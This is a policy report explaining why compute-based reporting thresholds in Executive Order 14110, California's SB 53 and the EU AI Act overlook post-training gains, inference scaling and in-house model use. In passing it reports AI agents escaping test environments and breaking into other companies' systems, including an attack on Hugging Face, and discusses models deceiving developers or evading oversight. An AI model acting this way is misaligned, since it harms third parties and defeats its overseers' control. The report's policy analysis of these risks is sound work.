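# Why training-compute reporting thresholds miss internal deployment and inference scaling

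## How a training-compute threshold works

Several laws require developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models to report to a government or the public once training a model has used more than a set amount of computation. Critics object that this rule does not account for capability gained after the main training run or by using more computation each time the model runs. They also say the reports contain little information about what developers do with models inside their own companies.

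A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. Training compute is the total number of operations that go into producing a model, as a given law counts them. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. A compute threshold is one kind of trigger, meaning any condition that brings a developer or a model under a duty, whether based on compute, money, use or capability. President Biden set the first threshold in October 2023, when Executive Order 14110 imposed reporting duties above 10^26 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act followed in 2024 with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth as high. Developers have moved quickly towards both thresholds. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, finds that training compute has grown by a factor of about 4.4 a year since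 2010, or tenfold about every nineteen months.

### From pre-training to use

A model consists largely of parameters, adjustable numbers that determine its output for a given input. In pre-training, the first large training run, a language model goes through trillions of tokens (pieces of text, often a word or part of one), predicting each next token, while the training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. The resulting model can continue a text but follows instructions poorly.

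Post-training covers all training of a model after pre-training. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. It can also include distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another model or process, usually one that takes more compute to run. These steps took little compute when lawmakers drew up the first thresholds. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute in the usual case and at 14% in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model.

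Running a trained model is called inference, and the compute it uses is inference compute. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but the total across hundreds of millions of users can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. A developer can also use more compute on each task, for instance by having the model write out long reasoning or produce many answers and keep the best one. Raising performance this way is called inference scaling.

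Deployment means putting the model to use. It includes public release and internal deployment, in which a company uses the model for its own work, whether or not the model ever reaches a customer. Internal deployment may start during post-training.

### Counting the operations

For a language model the sum is short:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, explains the factor of six. When a model processes a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, adding four. If the developer goes through the data more than once, the tokens count each time. Epoch AI counts only active parameters because many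 large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network and the idle parts perform no operations.

The example model is a hypothetical model with 2×10^11 (200 billion) active parameters, pre-trained on 3×10^13 (30 trillion) tokens. Its pre-training compute is 6 × 2×10^11 × 3×10^13 = 3.6×10^25 FLOP, more than three times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one.

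An outsider who does not know the size of the model can estimate its training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the run achieved. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical share for large runs. Nvidia's A100 chip has a peak of 312 trillion operations a second, so at 40% the example model would take about 33,000 of them running for 100 days. Someone who knew the number of chips and days but had to guess the share would estimate between 2.7×10^25 and 4.5×10^25 FLOP. That whole range lies between the two thresholds, but for a model close to one of them, the error could determine which side the estimate falls on. The European Commission (2025) sets out both methods in the annex to its guidelines on the AI Act, and PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that estimates must be accurate to within 30%.

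### Why regulators chose training compute

The choice of training compute rests on scaling laws, which researchers found by training many models of different sizes. As parameters, data and compute grow together, a model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, falls along a smooth curve. Lower loss tends to go with higher capability, meaning success at actual tasks. More capable models can do more damage if misused. People also use them more widely and rely on them more heavily, so their failures do more harm.

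The argument for thresholds runs from compute to loss, from loss to capability, and from capability to risk. Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, grant that none of these links is tight and call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". The problems start with the link from loss to capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that early models in the development of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and that performance jumped once training reached about 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which counts a nearly correct sum as a failure. That may well be right, but it doesn't remove the problem for regulators, because many of the outcomes they worry about are all-or-nothing too.

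Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds is largely practical. Developers plan large runs carefully and can estimate the compute before training starts, so a duty can apply before a model is trained or released. Companies that rent out computing can check the figure from chip use without seeing the model or its data. A developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold generally gets a less capable model, whereas it could make a model do badly on a particular test without losing anything else. Compute also tracks spending. At 2024 prices, Heim and Koessler estimate the chip time for a final run at about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, which would make the example model a $25 million run. Universities and small firms mostly stay well below that. The estimates assume cheap chip rental and leave out staff and earlier experiments, so actual budgets are larger.

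They want the threshold to serve only as a first filter. It should identify the models that warrant notification to the regulator, tests and a risk assessment, and the results of those tests and that assessment should decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk. The agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant has passed some level, and carries out a thorough study only if it has.

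They recommend counting only pre-training compute. They argue that the evidence for scaling laws concerns pre-training and that fine-tuning adds little to the total. Other firms also fine-tune the same model many times, so a rule that counted every round would require constant re-measurement. They acknowledge that this count excludes improvements made after pre-training, which by an estimate they cite can be equivalent to as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They therefore suggest setting the threshold with those gains in mind, perhaps an order of magnitude lower as a safety buffer, and they expect that such gains would not let a model skip several generations of pre-training.

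### The early objections

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) cites the same range of 5 to 20 but draws the opposite conclusion. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the language-model company Cohere, judged existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that much of what had improved models, including better data, distillation, written-out reasoning, access to tools and longer inputs, adds little or nothing to training compute. A user can give a model an entire book, or sensitive biological data, while using it, and a count of training operations will not include that.

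Her most striking evidence concerns small models. Llama-3 8B (8 billion parameters) easily outperformed Falcon 180B (180 billion). On a public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years. These comparisons are less damaging to compute thresholds than they look, because they rank models by parameters rather than operations. By the formula above, a small model trained on a lot of text can take as many operations to train as a large model trained on little. Newer methods also explain some of the gap, since the smaller model was developed later.

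That second point is a problem for a fixed threshold, though. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start would take about 6×10^24, which is below even the European threshold. Heim and Koessler want regulators to revise the number over time, but they point out that the right direction isn't obvious. The falling cost of capability is a reason to lower the threshold, but it also brings more small firms above it, which is a reason to raise it.

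Hooker also objected that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and that the rules did not say how to count them. For example, it was unclear whether the count for a system built from several models should include the training of all of them. She proposed replacing the fixed threshold with one that would adjust each year to cover the top 5–10% of models on an index of several measures, much as the European Union defines the risk of poverty relative to median income.

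Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper that draws on Hooker's essay, puts more weight on the last link, from capability to risk. A model that searches a historical archive and a similar one that summarises patients' notes may have used the same amount of training compute but pose quite different risks. Cohere compares the measure to judging the risk of electricity by its wattage, regardless of whether the current feeds a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. It also warns that developers will learn to raise performance while staying under the threshold. Cohere sells models and has an interest in how governments regulate them, but it concedes that thresholds have some merit and asks for other measures alongside them.

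The two sides nearly agree on how good a proxy training compute is. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker neglects what a threshold is for, since a filter need not measure risk accurately if a careful assessment follows. This is a good answer for models that the filter catches by mistake, because the assessment will clear them, but not for dangerous models below the threshold, because no assessment follows. How often dangerous models fall below the threshold depends on whether different developers' models improve by roughly the same factor after pre-training. If they do, ranking models by pre-training compute still works, and a regulator only has to move the threshold. If developers differ widely in how much compute they use after pre-training or when running the model, the ranking no longer works. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Hooker and repeats the criticism that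 current thresholds do not capture inference scaling.

### Executive Order 14110 and the parts of a duty

The legal core of the American order has four parts, and every reporting duty of this kind has some version of them.

- The sum settles which operations count. The order spoke of the computing power used to train a model, in integer or floating-point operations, and gave no detailed method of counting.
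- The line is the quantity that the sum must exceed. The order set it at 10^26 operations, and at 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data such as genomes.
- The event starts the duty. Companies had to notify the government of ongoing or planned development of such models, so they owed a report well before any release.
- The content is what the report must hold. Besides the notification, companies had to describe how they protected the model's parameters from theft and to share the results of red-teaming (tests in which people try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model), along with any measures they took in response.

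The order required the Secretary of Commerce to keep the technical conditions up to date. It also imposed a reporting duty on owners of computing clusters above a certain capacity. This trigger differs from a training-compute threshold because a cluster can run models as well as train them.

President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. The first model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, came out the following month. By those estimates, no publicly released model crossed the general threshold while the order was in force, although companies already had to report such training runs when they were under way or planned. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable, publicly announced models will exceed that threshold by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Other laws now use training-compute thresholds too, but with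 different compute totals and triggering events.

### Three gaps

The complaint at the head of this section runs together three faults, each of which lies in a different part of the duty.

A counting gap exists when a model gains capability from compute that the training total excludes or barely reflects. Suppose a law sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The example model, at 3.6×10^25 FLOP, is exempt, and it stays exempt even if its developer makes it far better at programming by letting it reason for an hour on each problem. Lowering the threshold enough to cover this model would also cover models with the same training total that nobody runs this way.

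A timing gap exists when the reporting duty begins after the model is already in use, or never begins. Suppose the threshold is 10^25, so the law covers the example model, but the duty starts on public release. The company finishes training in January, starts using the model internally that week, and releases it in July. The government receives no report for those six months, however accurately the company calculated the training compute. If the company never releases the model, the duty never starts.

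A content gap exists when the developer is covered but what it must report does not describe how the model is used. Suppose the law requires a notice in January that gives the total training compute, the security measures and the test results. Meanwhile, the company runs thousands of agents, which are copies of the model working in a loop with tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The company's agent compute is the total inference compute these agents use over a stated period. The agents may be doing the research and engineering for the next model, which is known as automated AI research. None of this would appear in the notice. Executive Order 14110 had this gap even though its reporting duty began early. It did not require companies to report how they used the model in-house, so counting more operations or moving the threshold would not have supplied that information.

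## What current laws count and when their duties begin

Since President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the main laws that use a training-compute threshold have been California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act. California's threshold is ten times higher than the EU's, but its law explicitly addresses internal use. The EU counts more kinds of computing toward its threshold and requires notice earlier, but lawyers disagree about whether its rules apply to a model that the developer never sells. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's.

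### What California counts

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) in September 2025, and its duties took effect in January 2026. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Executive Order 14110 used the same threshold, but the California definition also includes the main counting rule. The total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies.

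California's law counts post-training compute, so the complaint that threshold laws ignore it is wrong about this law's wording. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training, partly to avoid constant re-measurement. The example model used 3.6×10^25 FLOP in pre-training, so the developer would have to add more than 6.4×10^25 FLOP, about 1.8 times the original run, to pass the 10^26 threshold. It could do this with one reinforcement learning run or with five updates of 1.3×10^25 FLOP each, because the total carries over from one version to the next. Whether developers actually use that much compute after pre-training is a separate question.

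The definition does not mention the computing used to generate synthetic training data or to run the teacher model in distillation. A developer could argue that both uses are separate from the training run, and the law has no rule against that argument. The law also leaves "material modifications" undefined.

The law may cover a developer before its model counts as a frontier model. It covers a developer that has started training a frontier model and intends to use enough computing power to pass the threshold, so coverage begins at the start of a large run. But it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If a company plans a run of 2×10^26 operations and uses an early version internally at 8×10^25, it is a frontier developer, but it could argue that the version its staff are using is not yet a frontier model.

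The count also depends on who did the training. On the most natural reading, a company becomes a frontier developer only if it has itself used more than 10^26 operations to train a model or intends to. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model with a modest amount of computing would not be covered by the law, even though the finished model took more than 10^26 operations to produce.

### What California developers must report

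Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The basic report gives the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

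Large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, have heavier duties. Each must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. In its transparency reports, it must also summarise its risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators took part.

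The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

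The duty to issue a transparency report begins at deployment, which the law defines as making a model available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company never requires one. Separate duties cover in-house models. A large developer's framework must explain how it reviews risks before it uses a model extensively in-house, how it protects unreleased parameters from theft, and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing.

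This removes most of the timing gap for large developers. If a company started using a frontier model internally in January and released it in July, a summary would normally be due by about April. The company would have to keep providing summaries even if it never released the model.

The revenue threshold leaves the gap open for companies below it. A company that builds a frontier model only for its own use may have little revenue. It could raise billions of dollars from investors, train above 10^26 FLOP and run the model in-house for years without having to send the state any summaries. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

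The counting gap also affects internal use, because the summaries concern only "frontier models", not everything a large developer runs. A company with several models above the line would not have to provide a summary for using the example model in-house, even if it let the model reason for hours on each problem. The law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the line. Its whistleblower provisions, however, apply to risks from any foundation model, whatever its training compute. They protect employees responsible for critical-incident risk who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe from the company's activities.

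The widest gap is in what a summary must contain. The duty applies to "any assessment", and the legislature set no minimum content for a summary. A developer need not state how many agents it runs, how much inference compute they use, or how much of its research they carry out. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it cannot deny a known danger. But a short, truthful statement that the company assessed the risk from internal use and found it low might satisfy the law. Automated AI research would appear in the summary only if the company had concluded that it created a catastrophic risk in the statutory sense.

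In November 2026, an expert group convened by Newsom recommended that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). This would directly address the content gap, but none of the group's recommendations is law, as Wiblin noted in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* before the legislature's return on 7 December.

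### Who reads the summaries

The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The OES and the Attorney General may share reports of critical safety incidents and whistleblowers' reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the Legislature did not list the internal-use summaries among the documents they may share. Its stated reason for confidentiality is that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

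According to a committee analysis by the California Assembly (2025), late amendments to the bill made the internal-use assessments confidential to the OES instead of public. The analysis also lists changes that narrowed the bill by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropping models below the compute threshold, and removing a proposed power for the Attorney General to adjust the law's scope.

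Little is publicly known about the first year of internal-use summaries. In early 2026 the OES had not yet released its official reporting system and offered contact details on its website in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers. From January 2027 the OES must publish a yearly anonymised report, but only on critical safety incidents. The Attorney General will produce a parallel report on whistleblowers. Neither report has to state how many companies sent internal-use summaries, how often they sent them or what the summaries contained.

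Incident reports may not fill this gap either. Unauthorised access to a model's parameters and loss of control of a model count as critical safety incidents only if they result in death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if it undermines the developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. In summer 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other companies' systems, and these events do not clearly fit any of those categories. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways of extending incident reports to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). OpenAI had already asked for an amendment requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during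 training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI was in the middle of such an incident and had reasons to want clearer rules, and perhaps to be seen wanting them, but its request concerns a period when SB 53 requires very little reporting.

### Checking and changing the California rules

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the most extensive report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes a law that trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The argument for this arrangement is that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. A state that acts early may lock in ineffective policies, while one that waits for evidence may leave people exposed. A law that produces evidence is meant to make that choice easier.

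Ziosi and her colleagues expect that California will need to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. They also consider some basic questions unsettled, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed the frameworks should be. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the answers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and the OES.

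In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the Attorney General. The statute supports this objection. The OES reviews incident reports, but the legislature gave it no express power to inspect a company or to demand the full assessment behind a summary. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, and the maximum of $1 million per violation might do little to deter a $500 million company.

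Two further laws, signed in September 2026, set up a register of AI auditors and a state credential for independent verifiers. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, they do not require developers to obtain an audit. For now, they also do not oblige anyone to show a summary to the auditors or verifiers who could check it.

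By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Only the Legislature can adopt the changes. The department must consider whether a developer can tell, before it begins to train or deploy a model, that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both considerations favour training compute, which a company plans in advance, over inference compute, which depends on later use. The review could lead to changes in the threshold or in which compute counts toward it, but it does not cover what an internal-use summary must contain, so it would not fix the gap in those requirements.

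### What the European Union counts

The AI Act has two compute thresholds. The European Commission, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained only to play chess would not meet this criterion, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. The criterion is only a guide. Companies that place general-purpose models on the market must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

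The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The model's provider, defined as the company that develops it and places it on the market, must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The provider can contest the presumption by showing, for example with benchmark results, that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption, because they do not remove the model's capabilities.

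This procedure is close to the first filter that Heim and Koessler had in mind, because further review can clear a model that the threshold caught by mistake. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other criteria.

The European sum is broader than California's. Recital 111 of the Act (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the legal articles) describes training compute as covering activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Including synthetic data can substantially raise the count for a distilled model. If the example model generated 10^13 tokens of training data, with two operations per active parameter for each token, it would use 4×10^24 FLOP. Training a small model with 2×10^10 active parameters on those tokens would take 1.2×10^24 FLOP. The combined count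 would be 5.2×10^24 FLOP, more than four times the count for training alone, but still about half the European threshold.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, training after deployment counts toward the total, although Recital 111's reference to the time before deployment might suggest otherwise. In the Commission's view, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, and any later development by the same provider, before or after release, is part of the same model. A provider whose first estimate falls below 10^25 FLOP must therefore keep track of its compute and notify the Commission if the total exceeds that threshold or is going to.

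A firm that modifies another company's model, by contrast, becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, which would be 1.2×10^25 FLOP for the example model. If the firm does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model in the high-impact class. The Commission chose a relative test so that companies modifying small and large models would face the same rule. It accepts that few modifications currently reach a third and calls the criterion primarily forward-looking.

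The one-third rule also leaves a small counting gap. If a developer trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 threshold, and another firm then uses 2.9×10^24 FLOP to fine-tune it, the finished model has taken 1.19×10^25 FLOP. But the fine-tuning used slightly less than a third of the original training compute, so the second firm is not the provider under the Commission's test. The developer is responsible only for its own version, which is below the threshold. If the developer had done the same fine-tuning itself, it would have had to notify the Commission.

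### When the European duty begins

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission expects companies to estimate the total before a large run begins. The developer of the example model would therefore report 3.6×10^25 FLOP, to two significant figures, and its estimation method at about the time training started. SB 53 does not require developers to tell California that a large run is under way or that a model has passed 10^26 FLOP.

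There is almost no timing gap for a model headed for the European market, because the notice comes months before release and the duty to assess systemic risk continues through the model's whole life. But only a provider owes these duties, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes notification as applying to models "to be placed on the EU market". It is unclear whether a company that intends to keep a model in-house owes any of these duties.

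### Models that never reach the European market

On the narrow reading, a company that is the only user of its model has no duties under the Act, because a model is placed on the market only when it is first supplied commercially in the Union. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The philosopher Toby Ord likewise holds that oversight under the Act starts when a developer places a model on the EU market. Under Recital 97, the duties also do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

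The Commission reads the exception in Recital 97 to mean that some in-house use counts as placing a model on the market. Its examples include using a model for work that is "essential for providing a product or service to third parties" or that affects the rights of people in the Union. A company that never offers a model to customers, but relies on it to run a service they pay for, could therefore owe the full set of duties.

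The Act may also reach internal models through its rules on AI systems, which are products built around models. These rules cover putting a system into service, which can include a company's own use. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, makes this argument in a memorandum. The summary in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* concedes that internal models are "not obviously within the scope" of the Act but gives at least four interpretations that could bring them in. One applies to a developer, European or foreign, that puts a system into service by making it available for its own use in the EU.

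In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Andrš (2026) argues that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope just because they keep it in-house. Her example is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its technical report, OpenAI attributed the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model". Andrš thinks the question is especially important for AI systems that build their successors, because that work often takes place entirely inside the developer.

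The Commission considers training that follows a pre-training run to be part of the same model's life. If a company releases one version of a model and goes on training another from the same pre-training run for its researchers, the duties attached to the released version should then also cover the in-house one. To avoid this, the company would have to start a new pre-training run and keep everything that came out of it off the European market.

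How far the wide reading extends depends largely on whether research on the next model is "essential" to providing a product, and on where the developer uses its agents. An in-house agent that keeps a paid service running is clearly essential. It is much harder to say the same of an agent that designs experiments for a model that may go on sale next year, and a company could fairly describe that agent's work as research and development before any sale. A developer that runs its research agents only on American premises, for American staff, has a good argument against the interpretation based on own use in the EU, though it may still have to deal with the other interpretations.

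The wide reading is therefore persuasive for an in-house model that supports a European service or shares its pre-training with a released model. It is much weaker for a newly pre-trained research model that a company uses only outside the EU, which is also the kind of model a government would know least about. Nobody can be sure yet whether the wide reading is correct, because the guidelines are not binding, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the law authoritatively, and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models dates only from August 2026.

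Even if the wide reading prevails, neither the notice nor the Commission's account of the technical documentation includes the number of agents a company runs in-house, the inference compute they use or the research they do. The notice covers the amount of training compute and how the provider estimated it. The technical documentation, which the authorities see on request, covers such things as architecture, training data, computing resources and energy use. A thorough assessment of systemic risk might well discuss research agents, though, because the Commission includes risks that arise from a model's development or use.

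### New York, Illinois and the federal government

SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi and her colleagues. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the legal-news site Mondaq reported in April 2026. The Illinois law is Senate Bill 315. The most important provisions to compare are SB 53's requirement for regular summaries on internal use and the revenue threshold that limits it. A state that copied both would close the timing gap for companies with large revenues but leave it open for a well-funded developer with nothing on sale. A state that copied only the transparency reports, which are tied to release, would not cover internal use.

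No binding federal threshold has replaced Executive Order 14110. The government introduced a framework for reviewing models in summer 2026, but it is voluntary, so neither passing a given amount of compute nor using a model internally creates a duty under it. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the Governor of California, contrasts the state's plans with "the voluntary approach that has predominated in Washington". The press release has an obvious political purpose, but the contrast is accurate on this point. Companies may still voluntarily give the federal government more information than California requires, but they can also stop.

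A future federal law might displace some of the state duties. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also lets the OES accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule in place of California's incident reporting. That option is in the section on incidents, while the duty to send summaries on internal use is in another.

### Computing at the time of use

SB 53 and the AI Act count operations that go into training a model, but not inference compute at deployment. Running the example model takes about 4×10^11 FLOP per token. If a company's agents processed 10^14 tokens in a year, they would use about 4×10^25 FLOP, more than the model's pre-training, without bringing the model closer to either law's threshold.

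Inference can count toward the total if its output goes into training. Under Recital 111, the European total includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is technically inference. Reinforcement learning also requires inference, because the model must produce many attempts for the training procedure to score. Whether compute counts therefore depends on its purpose, not on the kind of computation. This makes the total harder to audit, because a company can use an agent's work today and train a model on the record of it next month.

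| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Original training run plus the developer's fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications; no rule on synthetic data | Pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, plus the provider's later training; separate one-third test for other companies |
| Line | More than 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption that the provider can contest |
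| Event | Start of training for coverage; release for transparency reports; internal use for the regular summaries | Within two weeks of passing the line or foreseeing it, for models bound for the EU market |
| Content | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports and confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Compute estimate and method, technical documentation, risk assessment and incident reports |
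| Power to change the line | Legislature, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology | Commission, by delegated act |
| Inference compute at deployment | Outside the sum | Outside the sum |
| Counting gap | Open for inference scaling and for capable models below the line; unclear for synthetic data | Open for inference scaling and for other companies' modifications below one-third |
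| Timing gap | Mostly closed for large developers; open for developers with revenue of $500 million or less | Mostly closed for models bound for the market; disputed for in-house models |
| Content gap | Open: no minimum content for summaries, and no figures on agents or automated AI research | Open: no specific duty to report in-house agents or automated AI research |

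## Capability added after the main training run

California and the European Union both count post-training compute towards their totals, but those totals can still understate how capable a model is, because some kinds of post-training add a lot of capability with very few operations.

### Why a little extra training can add so much

Pre-training exposes a model to a huge range of material, including many worked solutions, proofs and programs. But it only trains the model to predict the next token, so the model may answer a maths problem without working through it. Post-training mostly changes how the model uses what it learned in pre-training, which takes far less data than learning it did.

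The most important example is reinforcement learning (RL) on reasoning tasks. The developer chooses problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and coding tasks, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Over many rounds the model gets better at breaking a problem into parts, noticing mistakes and trying another approach. It also learns to use much longer reasoning well. OpenAI announced its first such "reasoning model", o1, in September 2024.

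Researchers measure improvements like this with the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have had to increase pre-training compute to get the same improvement. If a new technique raises the test score of a model trained with C operations to a level that would otherwise take C′ operations, the gain is C′/C. For the example model, a gain of ten on a maths test means that it scores as well as a model without the technique pre-trained with 3.6×10^26 FLOP.

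Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made the first systematic estimates, using published results to calculate the gain from a range of techniques. One was Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, at about 0.1% of the compute of pre-training. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. For the example model, 0.1% is 3.6×10^22 FLOP. If a developer added this much and reported the new total to two significant figures, as the European Commission asks, the reported number would not change.

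A gain on one test doesn't make the whole model better by that factor. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 at that task but none on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate, though they think the estimates together are informative. Many of the estimates are lower bounds, because the published results only showed that a small enhanced model had beaten a larger plain one. The range of 5 to 20 cited by Hooker and by Heim and Koessler is therefore not a ceiling, and nobody had measured the combined gain from several techniques.

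Later work puts reasoning models in the same range. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on three tests of science and maths. But Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that most of that gain came from reasoning about 30 times as long, which reinforcement learning made worthwhile but which takes extra compute each time the model runs.

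### How developers divide their compute

Until about September 2024, most language models took about 100 times as much compute to pre-train as to post-train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). With new reinforcement learning techniques, tripling post-training compute then helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and cost far less. Epoch AI estimates that a developer could cut pre-training compute about tenfold and still get the same performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training match what had previously taken $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

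The same trade would take the example model below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. With pre-training cut to 3.6×10^24 FLOP and post-training of 3.6×10^23, the total is about 4.0×10^24. Epoch AI describes the tenfold saving as rough, since it comes from limited data and varies with the test, but even a fourfold saving would bring the total to about 9.4×10^24.

OpenAI appears to have made a trade like this with GPT-5. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that continuing the pattern would have taken 10^27 FLOP of pre-training. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. OpenAI put its effort into post-training a smaller model, and the result outperformed GPT-4.5 on many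 useful tasks, including coding and search. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis goes further in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, claiming that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the GPT-4o base model, so that 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. This claim is hard to check from outside, but it fits Epoch AI's account.

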